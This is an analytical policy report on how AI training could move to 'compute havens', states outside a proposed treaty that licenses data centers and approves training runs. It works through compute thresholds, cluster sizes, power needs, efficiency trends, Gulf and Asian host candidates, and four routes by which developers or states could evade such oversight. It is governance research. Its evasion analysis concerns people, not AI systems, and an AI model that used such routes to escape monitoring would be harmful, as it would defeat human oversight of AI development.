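# Unlicensed compute havens: AI training in states outside a facility-licensing agreement

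## What a facility-licensing agreement covers and where its reach ends

A facility-licensing agreement is an international agreement under which large AI training may take place only in licensed data centers, and only after an authority has approved each run. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026, but there are a handful of proposals, two of them drafted clause by clause as treaties. Like other treaties, such an agreement would bind only the states that join it (members), not those that stay out (non-members). A developer in a member state who expects a delay or a refusal could look for a data center in a state that requires neither the license nor the approval. Whether the agreement achieves anything depends a good deal on how easy that is.

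### Training runs, chips and clusters

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The computer processes data, measures the error in the model's output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The first and usually largest stage, pre-training, produces a general model, and later stages, called post-training, adapt it. The result is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Using the finished model is called inference and is separate from training.

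The size of a training run is measured by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2, released four years earlier, according to Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for AI training in bulk. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and treaty drafters convert other chips into H100-equivalents. (US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, on which one H100 scores 15,840.) A cluster is a set of chips wired together closely enough to share a job, and a data center is the building that powers and cools it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist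 and colleagues, 2024) describes how advanced models come out of data centers with tens of thousands of these chips. Developers often rent that capacity from a cloud provider because building it costs so much. The developer and the owner of the chips can therefore come from two different countries, and the data center can stand in a third, called the host state.

Chips are easier to control than code or finished models, which cross borders in seconds, because chips have to travel as freight and only a few firms can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in chip production have only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The main chip firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Only about one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so a rule about them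 leaves nearly all other electronics alone. These chips also become outdated so quickly that stockpiling is a poor substitute for steady supply. Large clusters are hard to overlook too. In 2024 Belfield projected that the largest training run of 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people.

Critics of the comparison with nuclear controls object that AI is software, so there is nothing to inspect. Belfield agrees about the finished model but not about training. That distinction is fair, but it means control has to happen during training, because nobody can recall the weights once they have been released.

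The argument from chips will also weaken over time if developers learn to train across many scattered sites, or to reach the same capability with less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and a cluster too small to worry about now could produce it.

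### The MIRI drafts

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose staff think superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if it were built with anything like present methods. Their November 2025 agreement text is closely related to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters describe the numbers in both as best guesses.

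Both texts are closer to a moratorium than to a licensing scheme, and their permit procedure applies only to mid-sized runs. Members must ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP and all post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit is meant mainly for large models that already exist. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must be reported or approved beforehand, and anyone may carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission. The 10^24 ceiling is low. GPT-4's training used about twenty times that much compute, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. The international body could authorize exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

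The drafts call an approved site "declared" rather than "licensed", but the effect is similar. Within 120 days of entry into force, each member must find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, move it into a facility declared to the international body, and hand over a register of locations, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors get access, and if they cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft treaty requires the operator to switch them off. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule affects almost no private individuals. Chips count together if they share a site, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed the threshold. They also count together if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits a second in total or if they work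 on the same job, so splitting a cluster up does not avoid the rule.

The limit of 16 H100s means that an undeclared cluster just below it could soon reach the range of training that must be reported, but would need a long time to reach the banned range. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Under those assumptions, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. The other figures below are scaled from these, and somewhat overstate the speed of large clusters because coordination overhead grows with size.

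| Size of run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | under 2 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | 3.2 years | 12 days |

The middle row is the most worrying for unlicensed training abroad. A thousand chips in a non-member state can break a ceiling of 10^24 in under two weeks. Breaking a threshold of 10^26, the common figure in regulatory debates when Belfield wrote, takes a hundred thousand chips in the same time. The threshold therefore determines how large an offshore cluster has to be before it matters.

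Suppose a company in a member state of the draft treaty wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP on 256 H100s, which would take four or five days. Its cluster is already in a declared facility. The International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), which the treaty would create, monitors the cluster there through some mix of inspectors, cameras and power readings. Before the run begins, the company's government must submit a report with all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. ISIA staff must also get supervised access to the training data, and ISIA may refuse the run if that access is inadequate. It can ask for further documents, and it decides in advance which small changes the company may make to the procedure during training.

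If ISIA has not responded after 30 days, the run counts as approved. But ISIA can extend the period by giving notice that it needs more time, with no limit on the number of extensions. A run of less than a week may therefore wait a month in an easy case and indefinitely in a hard one. The government can appeal against excessive delay to the Director-General or to the Executive Council, a committee of 15 member states. The 30-day rule protects applicants if ISIA neglects their application, but does very little for them if ISIA is cautious and keeps extending the period.

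During the run, ISIA may monitor it, call for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model), and order a pause of this run or of a whole class of runs if the model shows worrying capabilities. Afterward it may require tests of the finished model. It keeps what it learns about the run confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it informs all members. If the run turns out to have passed 10^24 FLOP, the government has to report and stop it, and only ISIA can let it resume. If delay would be a security risk, the Director-General can change this threshold immediately, even during a run, for thirty days, after which the Executive Council has to agree.

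The November 2025 text by Scher and colleagues sets the same thresholds but has a much stricter approval process. No run above 10^22 FLOP may begin until on-site inspectors representing the United States and China have approved it in writing. Either side can withhold approval, a lack of response counts as refusal, and the code may use only techniques from an approved list. These rules reflect mistrust between the two powers, each of which would want to check for itself. A third country whose companies train models of this size would have to open their code and data to officials of two foreign governments and give each a veto. At the start, only those two governments would sit on the governing council. These terms may be necessary to get the United States and China to sign, but they also give other countries a reason to hesitate.

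### Belfield's three layers

Belfield wants frontier training to go ahead under supervision, introduced gradually over years or decades. The first layer is domestic. In 2024, companies were already telling some governments about very large training runs. Next, they would submit a risk assessment before each run, comparable to the safety case for a nuclear power plant. In time, a regulator would have to approve each run before it started, as regulators do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. Belfield also proposes security standards, audits of large data centers, and a second decision before a model is released. A company that refused to comply could not lawfully accumulate the chips.

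The second layer is an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to harmonize the national regimes, check on them, and spread the technology's benefits. Belfield does not expect intrusive inspection early on, and notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding.

Behind both stands a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. (A fourth institution in the paper, a joint US-allied project to build frontier AI, is a separate matter.)

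Belfield's proposal differs from the MIRI drafts in two ways that affect what falls outside the agreement. Belfield's threshold is meant to rise over time so that it catches only the few largest systems. MIRI worries about a trend that would push a safe threshold down, along with the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch. The MIRI drafts also build on a deal between the United States and China, while Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely. China, which has leading AI developers of its own, would then be the most important non-member.

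### What governments have now

Existing law contains parts of such an agreement but does not license training runs. US export controls, in place since October 2022, govern where advanced chips may go but do not require a regulator to review each training run. The EU AI Act uses training compute to identify models for extra scrutiny, but developers do not need permission to begin training. Both Belfield and Heim and colleagues also relied on US Executive Order 14110, which required reports on very large runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Britain hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the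 compact's four guardrails as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. A state could honor all four without licensing any facilities, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that even this compact would need the support of the United States and China.

The nearest thing to a training permit is a bill in the US Congress. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the bill would in effect create a permit for work on advanced AI. If it passed, the United States would have no treaty partners in dealing with unlicensed training elsewhere.

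### Compute havens and four ways around the agreement

Under both MIRI texts, a member promises not to conduct a prohibited run itself and not to permit one by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Their definitions cover FLOP, chips and clusters in detail but leave "jurisdiction" undefined. The term certainly includes the member's territory. It is less clear whether it covers a company that has its headquarters in a member state but trains on a cluster in a non-member. States sometimes regulate what their own companies do abroad, so the clause could be read to include such a run, but a drafter who wants that result would do well to state it. The duty to keep clusters in declared facilities has a more practical limit, because the host state controls access to the site. The drafts also include a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members and, as a last resort, allow action against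 dangerous projects anywhere, but these measures do not bring a non-member's data centers under the licensing system.

A compute haven is a non-member state that hosts large AI clusters without requiring a facility license or run approval. The term comes from Belfield, who uses it by analogy with a tax haven and argues that states with their own AI rules would refuse to sell chips to a country that planned to undercut them. Belfield is describing a deliberate strategy, but the definition here also includes states that have simply never joined. Heim and colleagues raise the same concern, writing that oversight of cloud providers depends on adoption by many countries because AI work may otherwise move to places with laxer rules. The tax analogy is imperfect in a way that favors members, since a compute haven needs a building full of scarce hardware and the power to run it, while profits can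 be moved on paper.

Unlicensed training could end up in a haven in four ways. These can overlap (a lab that rents a foreign government's cluster may later move its staff there), but they differ in whom members can hold responsible.

1. A developer moves. The company takes its registration and its key staff to the non-member and trains there. It now answers to the host state's law. Its former home keeps at most some hold over its own citizens and over the goods and services that the company still needs to buy.

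2. A developer stays but trains abroad. The company keeps its headquarters in a member state and uses a data center in the non-member, through a subsidiary or simply by renting chips and working on them over a network (remote access). Perhaps no chip and no employee crosses a border. The home state can still punish the company, provided that its law covers runs abroad and that it learns of the run.

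3. The host state runs its own program. A non-member's government trains models on its own soil for its own purposes. It has broken no promise, and there may be no foreign company for a member to regulate, which leaves dealings between governments. Scher and colleagues name countries outside the agreement as one of two actors that could cause it to fail.

4. A member secretly uses a non-member's territory. The other actor on their list is a covert state-backed project inside a member country, and such a project could be put offshore. This would be a plain breach, since a member's promise not to conduct prohibited runs has no territorial limit in either draft. But the inspectors who may enter the member's declared facilities have no right of entry where the chips actually are, and the host state, which never signed, owes them no explanation.

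## Working out which states could host unlicensed training

All four ways around a licensing agreement rely on a data center in a non-member state, so the number of possible havens depends on how big that data center has to be. Unlicensed training needs a much smaller site than the gigawatt projects that make the news. If it needed one that large, only a few rich states with spare power could host it, and members could watch them all.

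### How big a site has to be

This example assumes a training run of 10^26 FLOP and a developer who can wait 100 days for the result. Chips in a large cluster lose time waiting for data from one another, so it also assumes that each H100 achieves 40% of its maximum of 990 trillion operations a second.

- Work per chip: 0.4 × 990 × 10^12 operations a second × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds = 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP
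- Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.4 × 10^21) = about 29,000

Each chip needs electricity for itself, its server and its cooling. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but with overheads a cluster can draw up to about 1,500 watts per chip, according to *How much energy does ChatGPT use* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware behind AI. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82 for the processors, switches and storage around the chips, and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses in a specialized AI data center. That makes 1.45 kilowatts per chip, or about 42 megawatts (MW) for the whole cluster. The 1.14 is a US average for 2023, and a site in a hot country would probably have a higher factor. With 1.43, the average for all US data centers, the total is 53 MW.

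A developer could manage with a smaller cluster by using its chips more efficiently or training for longer. Scher and colleagues assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which would reduce the cluster to about 11,700 chips and 17 MW, and a 200-day run would halve both figures. But the calculation covers only the final run. Developers also use chips for experiments, failed attempts and producing synthetic training data, so a lab that had to work out its own methods would want several times as many chips, though a lab that already had tested methods might not.

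A one-gigawatt site could power about 690,000 H100s, which on paper would finish the same run in a little over four days. Some American projects are larger. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s at that site in late 2028. Companies build on this scale to train bigger models, run many experiments at once and serve their customers, but crossing a threshold of 10^26 does not require a site this large.

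### How fast the requirement shrinks

The 29,000 chips are also a figure for today. As training methods improve, the same capability takes less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less by placing 179 models on a single capability scale, which they built from the models' scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

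C = k log F + b

Here C is capability and F is the FLOP used in training. The slope k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

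At that rate, a model that needs 29,000 H100s to train today would need 4,900 a year from now, and the site's power demand would fall from 42 MW to 7 MW. Scher and colleagues cite an older estimate, in which the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. The table uses both rates.

| Years from now | Shrinking 3× a year | Shrinking 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 chips, 42 MW | 29,000 chips, 42 MW |
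| 1 | 9,700 chips, 14 MW | 4,900 chips, 7 MW |
| 2 | 3,200 chips, 4.7 MW | 810 chips, 1.2 MW |
| 3 | 1,100 chips, 1.6 MW | 135 chips, 0.2 MW |

The sixfold rate is uncertain. Two of the LLaMA families imply a factor of four or five and the third a factor of twenty, and Ho and colleagues report a full range of 1 (no shrinkage) to 50. They also left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. A lab in a haven could well use distillation if it had access to someone else's system. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that the rate is the same for small and large runs, because they lacked the data to check.

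Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt that last assumption. They trained small language models using an older design, the LSTM, and its replacement, the transformer, and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same error. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Most of the other improvements they tested gave small benefits that were the same at every size and totalled less than tenfold. If recent advances resemble the transformer, a developer who shrinks a run loses part of the efficiency gain that was supposed to make the smaller run sufficient, and the lower rows of the table would be reached later than it shows. But their largest models had 29 million parameters, thousands of times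 fewer than current ones, and the advances they studied ended in 2023. Neither paper shows what happens between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the range that matters for a licensing threshold.

For planning, threefold a year seems a reasonable central case and sixfold a cautious one. Even at the threefold rate, monitoring has to cover a large amount of compute from the start or keep expanding, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

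Recent statements from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that small training runs can already produce capable models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, which cites the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Some of those models advanced the frontier when they came out. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for regulating large developers since June 2026. The EU AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute poses systemic risk. A run of that size takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days and 4 MW of power.

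On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more. Nesov guesses that training Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's top models, took about 3 × 10^26, and that newer methods would achieve the same result with about 10^26. If this outsider's estimate is right, the 42 MW cluster could reproduce a model that was recently among the best in the world. That would take a very good team, since McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than most of its competitors.

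An agreement could in principle stop counting FLOP and limit capability more directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers a shared limit for the leading labs based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. That may work among companies that publish their figures. It would not work for a haven, because outsiders may be able to see a building and its power supply but cannot test the model inside.

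Gigawatt sites matter to anyone who wants to stay ahead of the frontier for years. A host that only wants a model above an agreement's limit needs a few tens of megawatts today if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, and about 4 megawatts if it is 10^25. The MIRI drafts set the limit at 10^24, which takes 290 chips and less than half a megawatt to reach, so almost no country is too small to host the training.

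### The 2023 map of AI chips

If a few megawatts are enough, the next question is where the chips already are. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map them worldwide. The researchers took a census of six large cloud providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. As of October 2023, these companies listed 187 cloud regions (groups of linked data centers near a named city) in 39 countries. For each region, the researchers recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent, and they interviewed ten experts to help interpret the results.

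Customers could rent chips of this kind in 101 regions across 30 countries. China had 27 of those regions and the United States had 22, and together they had almost as many as the rest of the world. The newest chip, the H100, was available only in the United States and the Netherlands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted the remaining countries by their best chip. Fifteen had H100s or the older A100, which meant they could host serious training, and the researchers called this group the Compute North. Thirteen had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running finished models, and were called the Compute South. All other countries were called the Compute Desert.

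The map has obvious gaps as a guide to possible havens. It counts regions but not the chips in each one, because the cloud companies keep those numbers secret and none of the experts would disclose any. It also leaves out Google's own AI chips, smaller cloud firms, private clusters and government machines. Finland's only cloud region, for example, had no AI chips on the list, yet the country's LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani has 11,912 AMD processors. They are slower than H100s, but such a cluster is not far from what the sixfold trend would require next year.

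The map also went out of date quickly. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had three cloud regions and no AI chips in any of them. Two years later its government was negotiating for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The experts had said that chips were concentrated in the United States partly because developers could send a training job to a distant data center with little loss of performance, so cloud companies had no reason to spread their best hardware around. That reasoning depends on the customers being commercial. A government that pays for a cluster for prestige or independence can put it wherever it likes.

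Most of the hardware is still in two countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data that put the United States at about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China at about 15%. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts of power. The remaining tenth would therefore use about 3 gigawatts, enough for around seventy clusters of the size calculated above. This is a crude estimate, since the two figures cover different sets of chips and many of the chips outside the United States and China are in countries that would join an agreement. Still, it suggests that countries other than these two have plenty of hardware for a run of 10^26.

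### Seven questions about a candidate host

A screen for possible hosts has to cover more than hardware. These seven questions should identify the serious candidates, and an analyst can answer most of them from public records.

1. How many AI chips are installed, and who operates them? Only chips in working racks count. Announced chips belong on a watch list. The analyst should convert everything to H100-equivalents and keep chips that the host's own companies run apart from those that a foreign cloud company runs on its soil, because the government can redirect the former much more easily.

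2. Can the grid, or a dedicated power plant, deliver about 50 MW to one site? Few middle-income countries would fail. The UAE's planned campus of 5 gigawatts could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. That puts national demand at around 20 gigawatts, of which a 42 MW cluster would take a five-hundredth.

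3. Is there money? Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 29,000 would come to roughly $900 million before the cost of the building, and 4,900 to about $150 million. The larger sum is serious money for most countries and for most companies. The smaller one is within reach of a great many.

4. Are the network links good enough? For training this is a weak test. A voice assistant has to be near its users, but a training job can run on another continent, and the developer needs only to get the data in and the finished weights out. The links between chips inside the building matter much more, and they come with the hardware.

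5. Who would do the work? Training a large model is a hard engineering problem, and access to compute does not by itself produce a powerful one, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out. The best evidence is a local lab that has already trained a large model. Researchers can also work remotely, in which case the host needs only enough technicians to keep the cluster running.

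6. What do its laws and its government's statements say about oversight? It helps to know whether data centers have to register, whether officials may ask what a cluster is doing, and whether the state has ever let foreign inspectors in.

7. Who could cut it off? Nearly every candidate depends on the United States for chips and often for the company that runs the cloud as well. A few could turn to China. The answer helps members only if the supplier is itself a member.

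Whether a state could host a run this year depends on its chips and staff. If it has neither, its electricity supply and money determine how soon it could catch up. The law and the state's dependence on suppliers affect whether its government would permit a run that those suppliers oppose. An analyst should repeat the assessment at least once a year, lowering the chip threshold each time.

### The Gulf states

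The UAE scores high on nearly every criterion. In May 2025 its president and President Trump unveiled Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data center, the first on a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. Much less exists so far. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the completion date for the first 200 MW. That is 4% of the planned campus, but it could power about 138,000 H100s, nearly five times what a 10^26 run needs.

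The campus may also be split up. After Iranian attacks on the Gulf, planners began to redesign it as a network of smaller sites around the country, some of them underground, according to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. If it goes ahead, the UAE would have many sites of unremarkable size instead of one well-known campus, and many of them would be big enough for a large training run.

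The UAE offers its partners capital and a place to build data centres. G42, the country's leading AI company, is paying for and building Stargate UAE, while OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms are to run the models and the cloud. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) reports that a preliminary agreement with Washington would provide up to 500,000 chips a year, with 400,000 expected to go to American companies operating in the UAE and 100,000 to G42's own systems. Each chip does at least twice the 16-bit work of an H100, so G42's allocation for a single year would be several times larger than the cluster calculated above. The UAE also has its own model developers. The government-backed Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, one of the largest openly available models at the time, in 2023. G42's chief executive has presented AI services as a possible export business,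 which suggests that foreign customers would be welcome.

Saudi Arabia has announced more, but less of it is confirmed. The sovereign wealth fund owns the national champion, HUMAIN, and the crown prince chairs it. Its two big American partners are Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. HUMAIN and Amazon are investing more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", a cluster for large-scale training and deployment in which Amazon would run the cloud and HUMAIN would build Saudi language models. With Nvidia, HUMAIN plans a chain of data centers that it would own and operate itself, starting with 18,000 Blackwell GB300 chips in a planned 500 MW cluster. HUMAIN says it plans 6.6 gigawatts in all and aims to handle 7% of the world's AI work by 2030.

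The first 18,000 chips would probably be enough for a 10^26 run in 100 days, since they are worth at least 36,000 H100s. They would first have to be delivered, and as of October 2025 Chavez found no published US export license for them. Chavez rates the Nvidia project as giving the host country the most autonomy of the four Gulf deals in the study, which makes it the most important one for a licensing agreement. An unapproved run in the UAE would mostly have to take place where American cloud operators could notice it. In HUMAIN's own data centers, by contrast, the Saudi state would own the building, the chips and the company that decides what to train.

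### Malaysia and Norway

Malaysia's AI chips belong to many companies and serve tenants from several countries, with no single national project comparable to Stargate UAE. In the 2023 census, the country had one cloud region with AI chips, all of them V100s. Developers have since built many data centers, especially in the state of Johor, which is next to Singapore and has cheaper land and power. The government attracts them with tax incentives.

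A secret state program seems less likely in Malaysia than a foreign developer quietly renting data center space, perhaps through an intermediary. Approved or announced gigawatts are a poor measure of this risk. A useful inventory would list each site in Johor with its actual power draw, installed chips, operator and main tenant. Malaysia depends on American chips as much as the Gulf does, and it trades heavily with both the United States and China, so pressure from either might keep it from hosting unlicensed training, and pressure from both almost certainly would.

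Norway passes the energy test easily, with abundant hydropower and a climate that keeps cooling costs down. The census found only one cloud region there, with no AI chips in it, so in 2023 Norway was part of the Compute Desert along with the UAE. But Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway has since required data center operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. It would therefore be a poor choice for a developer who wants to escape attention, even if it never joined an agreement. Unlike a license, registration would not give Norwegian officials the power to refuse a training run, but they would know whom to ask about one.

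Ranking potential hosts by electricity supply can be misleading. Norway and the UAE both have plenty of electricity, and in 2023 neither had any AI chips in the six companies' clouds. Since then the UAE has attracted far larger AI projects than Norway, because its government decided to spend the money and the US government was willing to make a deal.

### What hosts have accepted in return for chips

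A government that courts data centers may still accept outside control over them, as the UAE did. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement that the US and UAE governments helped to negotiate. Its text is secret, but Chavez pieced together the main terms from public statements and reporting. G42 must comply with US export law, check the identity of its customers and keep Chinese entities out. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts. Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault" that would wall off the chips and the model weights from the rest of the building.

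G42 went further than the agreement required. It removed its Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, and began to screen business partners against a US government list. For the much larger shipments to come, Chavez expected US licenses for both the UAE and Saudi Arabia to ban Chinese technology and staff, require logs and audits, and give the United States a right of inspection. It would be remarkable for two states that guard their sovereignty closely to let a foreign government into facilities they regard as national assets, and a facility-licensing agreement would require similar access.

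One reason not to make too much of this is that the terms are about who gets the chips, and above all about keeping them from China. None of the terms Chavez describes would require G42 or HUMAIN to get permission before starting a training run. Even the strictest US program for approving foreign data centers, which no Gulf operator appeared to have joined by October 2025, does not necessarily let the US government see how operators allocate computing power or train models. A licensing body could reuse the logs and inspection visits, but it would need new powers to approve or refuse a run.

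Coverage is also uneven. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 seems to cover only the part of G42's data centers where Microsoft runs the cloud, not G42's other projects. By October 2025, Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement, only a general framework between the US and UAE governments and broad Emirati promises to protect American technology. Saudi Arabia had published less than that. HUMAIN's own data centers, where the host would have the most control, therefore had the fewest known safeguards.

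Even good terms can weaken over time. Chavez calls this "drift" and gives the example of a Gulf operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, then some cooling, then another building. Each step looks minor and seems to comply with the rules, but after several rounds the site is running well beyond the capacity that American officials reviewed. For a licensing agreement, even one of these increments is big enough to matter, because a few thousand chips are about what a 10^25 run needs now.

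Still, the Gulf deals show that these governments will accept oversight if they get enough computing power in return. So far they have accepted it from the United States, because it controls the supply. If the United States belonged to a licensing agreement, its Gulf partners would have strong reasons to accept facility licenses and run approval as well. If it stayed out, American officials would still use the inspection clauses to look for Chinese customers in the data centers, but they would have no reason to stop an unlicensed run by anyone else.

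## Judging whether developers would move

Many states could host an unlicensed training run, but developers would still have to go there. A large AI company would probably fail if it tried to leave the United States against the government's wishes. Sending one training job abroad without relocating takes little more than a lease, and Chinese developers already do this. The people drafting an agreement should worry more about these jobs than about the relocations that companies sometimes threaten.

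### Why large companies may be stuck in the United States

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, considers a company that wants to escape the US government's reach altogether. The company might be leaving because of heavy regulation, a decline in democracy, or officials who use their powers to punish it. Renting compute from an American cloud provider would not help, because the government could give the provider orders. The company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.

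The president could block most of that without a new vote in Congress. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US export control rules, moving AI chips out of the country counts as an export even if the owner stays the same. If there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Almost any relocation would involve such a transaction. Executives who went ahead despite a block could go to prison.

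The company also could not move in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the move. A frontier company would need to move millions of chips out of data centers that the government already knows about, whereas chip smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time.

A US developer could abandon its hardware and start again abroad, but Redwood Research thinks it would lose its competitive position. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centers in the United States. Chip manufacturers rely on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply replacements. Every large international bank wants to keep doing business in the United States and would have to turn the company away. Taking the model weights along would be illegal, and a strong model that appeared abroad without a long training run would look very suspicious.

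Redwood Research expects the US government to use these powers even against a developer that moves to an allied country. It points out that the United States has threatened allies over chip exports to China and used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. If this is right, lawmakers can largely ignore a frontier company's threat to leave over a new rule.

### Where the argument is weaker

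Chip controls work best against a company that wants to stay at the frontier. A developer that only wants to exceed an agreement's limit needs far fewer chips. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, about 2,900 H100s would be enough, which is the size of a single smuggler's batch. Chips can also go straight from an Asian factory to a foreign data center without passing through the United States. The US government can still refuse the export license, but it has to decide at the time of sale, perhaps years before anyone plans an unlicensed run.

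The legal basis for using the emergency powers is less certain, because the threat has to come from abroad and the company would be American. Redwood Research reads this condition broadly and argues that losing control of frontier AI would meet it. It also thinks that a recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs does not apply to a freeze, which is a restriction rather than a tax. A court might disagree, but a company that cannot pay its staff for six months is in serious trouble even if it wins the case, so the legal doubt may not reassure it much.

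Developers vary more in how much they depend on American clouds and banks. That dependence would hold back any company that needs private investors and customers around the world. A lab funded by a Gulf sovereign wealth fund and housed in the fund's own data center would need American clouds and banks much less, but it would still need chips from American suppliers.

A developer that moved its headquarters abroad would certainly attract attention, but one that only rented a cluster there might not. Redwood Research limits its argument to companies that want to escape the US government's reach. A developer that trains abroad but keeps its head office in California has not escaped, because its executives, bank accounts and other data centers are still within that reach. Whether this deters the company depends on whether American law covers the training run and whether officials hear about it.

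All these steps depend on the government wanting to stop the move. The evidence that it would is mostly about keeping America's lead in AI. In July 2025, for example, the White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative". But a government can want that lead and care little about licensing. A president who regretted joining the agreement might be happy for an American company to do its largest training runs in the Gulf, on American chips. If the United States never joined, the same powers would keep the leading developers inside the largest non-member.

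Members other than the United States would have less leverage. A British or French government could punish a company at home but could not cut it off from Nvidia's chips or from dollars without American help.

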